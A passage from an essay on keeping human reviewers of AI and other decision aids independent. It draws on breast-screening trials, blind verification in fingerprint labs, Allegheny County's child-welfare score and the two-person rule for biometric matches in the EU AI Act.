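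Second readers also corrected more mistakes when they knew the source of the first opinion (19.1 per cent) than when they didn't (13.6 per cent). But they rejected 13 correct AI marks on cancers and no correct human ones.

The study's numbers are not fully consistent. Its table of paired results contains 446 wrong first opinions, while the accuracies of the AI and human first readers imply about 365. The direction of the findings is therefore more reliable than the exact size of the effect.

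That table also shows that the second reader was a weak check on cancers the first reader missed. The second reader missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first had missed, but rejected only 13 of the 316 that the first had found. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about six cancers instead of 32. The error correlation is about 0.6, so by the effective-number formula the two readers were worth about 1.2 independent ones. Seeing the first opinion can't account for all of this, because some cancers are hard for everyone.

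### Arbitrators who know the machine's answer

Keeping the first readers apart achieves less if the people who settle disagreements give little weight to a suspicion raised by only one reader. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports a 2025 follow-up of ScreenTrustCAD, in which discussion panels recalled 14.2 per cent of women flagged by a radiologist but only 4.6 per cent of those flagged by the AI. Among the women recalled, 3.4 per cent of those flagged by a radiologist had cancer, compared with 22 per cent of those flagged by the AI.

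For every 1,000 examinations that the AI flagged, panels recalled 46 women and found about ten cancers, compared with 142 recalls and about five cancers for every 1,000 that a radiologist flagged. The panels were either very good at picking out the AI's correct warnings or too quick to dismiss its warnings. Only later diagnoses among the women they did not recall could show which.

The radiologists who raised a suspicion without the AI's support are the closest equivalent to an unaided cell that disagrees with an aided one. Panels that could see the AI's scores dismissed 86 per cent of these suspicions. Most of the dismissals were probably right, given how few of the recalled women had cancer. But every panel had the scores, so the trial can't show how many more of these suspicions a panel would have upheld from the images alone.

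Longer follow-up shows that arbitrators can miss cancers when they overrule a machine. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took records from two London centres and replaced the second reader's original verdict with an AI's. Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases. The researchers knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

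Arbitrators correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it flagged for recall. They also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer. Most of these cancers were originally found only between screens or at the next screen three years later, so they were difficult cases.

| Cancers that the original screening missed | Flagged before arbitration | Recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
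| Found between screens: two human readers | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Found between screens: one human and the AI | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Found at the next screen: two human readers | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Found at the next screen: one human and the AI | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The AI's warnings could have helped arbitrators find many of these cancers earlier, but arbitrators rejected most of the warnings, sometimes with good reason. Researchers knew the tumour's position in 84 of the 93 overruled cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place, where an arbitrator would have seen healthy tissue. Arbitrators could also compare new images with old ones, which the AI didn't do.

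A command post that overrules an unaided cell might make the same mistake, especially if the cell reports only a verdict such as "no attack". Colleagues could check that verdict more easily if the officer added that the infrared image shows a stationary fire. The people settling the disagreement could also record their own judgment before learning which cell had used the software. Warren and colleagues could easily have added this step to their study, because arbitrators looked at the images before seeing the AI's marks and the human reader's opinion together, but the researchers recorded only the final decision.

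### The cost in staff time

The effect on workload depends on which cases an organisation sends to arbitration. One of the London centres arbitrated only disagreements, and using the AI as the second reader raised its arbitrations by 142 per cent, from 891 to 2,158. The other centre already arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall, so its total rose by 22 per cent, from 2,558 to 3,125.

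The AI still saved time because it replaced one human reading of every mammogram it could handle. Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. On that assumption, the saving in reading time calculated from the counts is about a third at each centre, though they report 36 and 44 per cent. At the first centre, an arbitration would have to take as long as 18 readings to cancel the saving. But the AI could not process 8.7 per cent of examinations, such as those of women with implants, and these would still need two human readers.

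Those savings come from removing a human reviewer. An organisation that keeps all its reviewers and adds a separate machine opinion saves no readings and has more disagreements to settle. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes such an arrangement, in which the AI could send cases that neither radiologist had flagged to the consensus meeting. In ScreenTrustCAD, the same arrangement found 269 cancers instead of 250.

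A screening panel can discuss a mammogram days after the first reading, but a command post with three minutes for an assessment would need a rule for disputes it can't settle in time.

### Hints through case selection

PRAIM shows how staff can learn an AI's result even when their screen doesn't display it. The "normal" tags appeared in the list of examinations waiting to be read. Some radiologists read all the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to the ordinary viewer for the rest. The ordinary viewer didn't display the AI's results, but the radiologists already knew that the remaining examinations had not been tagged normal. They switched for practical reasons, such as better zoom controls. The study's designers had not anticipated this, and Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis.

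MASAI's design created a version of this leak. A radiologist who received an examination for double reading could infer that the AI had given it a score of 10, and hiding the AI's marks from the second reader would not prevent this. If that score covers a tenth of examinations and 87 per cent of cancers, a woman sent for double reading is almost nine times as likely as average to have cancer.

The mix of cases can change readers' judgments even if nobody mentions a machine. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues asked three radiologists to reread 758 mammograms. Half of the women had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening, but the radiologists did not know this. After double reading and discussion, they recalled 81 per cent of the women with cancer and 33 per cent of the healthy women, compared with 61 per cent and 2 per cent for the original screeners. The researchers think the radiologists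 gradually noticed how many cancers were on the list and became quicker to suspect one. The radiologists also lacked earlier mammograms, which may explain some of the false alarms.

The same radiologists repeated the task at least six weeks later with the AI's output. They recalled fewer healthy women (14 per cent) but also fewer women with cancer (75 per cent). Between the two readings, they changed 168 verdicts from suspicious to normal and only six the other way. Of the changes to normal, 57 were wrong. The AI had shifted the verdicts of readers who worked separately in the same direction, although they all used the AI second, so practice may also have contributed.

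If an unaided warning centre received only events that the software had flagged as alarming, its officers would soon learn that any event they received had been flagged. Adding a random sample of unflagged events, in the same format and without labels, would weaken this hint but give officers more harmless events to review.

### Blind verification in fingerprint laboratories

Blind verification, which hides the first fingerprint examiner's conclusion from the second, can leak that conclusion in the same way. If a laboratory sends only identifications for verification, the second examiner can guess it from receiving the case.

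To prevent this, a laboratory has to send some exclusions and inconclusive comparisons for verification too. If it verifies 300 identifications a year, mixing in 300 other comparisons would double the number of verifications. Each verification may also take longer, because the second examiner has to find the relevant features instead of checking ones that a colleague has marked.

After the Mayfield case, the FBI began requiring examiners to record the features of a crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's. With this judge-first design, the record would show which features an examiner added after seeing a clear print for comparison, though it wouldn't stop the examiner from misreading a blurred one. The procedure requires little beyond the time needed to keep the record. The FBI uses blind verification more selectively, for example when a case depends on a single print.

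Many laboratories have been slow to adopt procedures that hide information from examiners. In 2014, a U.S. Justice Department census found that only about one in ten publicly funded crime laboratories used blind proficiency tests, in which examiners don't know that a case is a test. That figure gives only a rough idea of how common blind verification might be, because it is a different practice. Both require someone other than the examiner to control what the examiner sees. Houston's forensic laboratory has separate staff to manage cases and deal with the police, but a laboratory with two fingerprint examiners may have nobody to spare.

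Laboratories can also remove the similarity scores from the candidate list that a database search produces. This takes no extra time, but the order still suggests which candidate the software ranked highest, and order alone influenced examiners in Dror's experiment. Shuffling the list removes that hint. Shuffling adds almost no work if the rules already require examiners to compare every candidate, but if they stop at the true match and it is usually first, shuffling a list of 15 raises the average number of comparisons from about one to eight.

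Neither change removes a misleadingly similar print, such as Mayfield's, from the list.

### Allegheny County's child-welfare score

Since 2016, the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records to estimate the risk that a child will later be removed from home. Hotline staff and their supervisors see the tool's score, from 1 to 20, when deciding whether to investigate a report. The county withholds the score from the caseworkers who then investigate the family, to avoid biasing their findings.

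Hiding the score from caseworkers lets them visit the home and speak to the family without anchoring on it, which gives them a chance to correct a score that was too high. But they can't correct a score that was too low if it led hotline staff to close the report, because the case never reaches them. An unaided reviewer at the second stage of a process can catch only mistakes in the cases that the first stage passes on, while one who works in parallel can also catch mistakes in the cases that the first stage rejects.

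Caseworkers also know that somebody thought the report deserved an investigation, so if the allegation seems minor, they may guess that the score was high. They may also look up some of the same records that the tool used. If an old entry wrongly describes an earlier incident, it could raise the score and separately mislead the caseworker. Hiding the score prevents caseworkers from anchoring on the tool's conclusion but doesn't remove this shared source of error.

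### Two people and one biometric match

The European Union's AI Act requires more human reviewers instead of hiding the machine's answer from them. Article 14(5) applies to high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with suitable competence, training and authority. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, so it may not cover some of the most consequential uses.

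The Act's introductory text says that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified. It allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, and says it could be enough for the system's logs to record their separate checks. It does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer or of the software's proposed match. Two officers who each look at the same pair of photographs and press "confirm" could therefore satisfy the wording.

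How much a second officer's check helps depends on which wrong matches each officer accepts. Suppose an officer accepts 20 per cent of wrong matches on average. If two officers' errors were independent, both would accept 4 per cent. But a search of a large database tends to find people who look alike. If one wrong match in ten is a close lookalike that each officer accepts 90 per cent of the time, and each accepts 12 per cent of the others, both officers accept about 9 per cent. That is better than one officer alone, but more than twice the rate for independent errors. The rate may be higher still if the second officer knows that the first has confirmed the match.

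Blind verification could make the second check more useful. The second officer could compare the original image with several similar faces, shown in random order, without knowing which one the software had chosen. A close lookalike might still fool both officers, so at least one of them should also check something that doesn't depend on the face, such as whether the person was in another city at the time.
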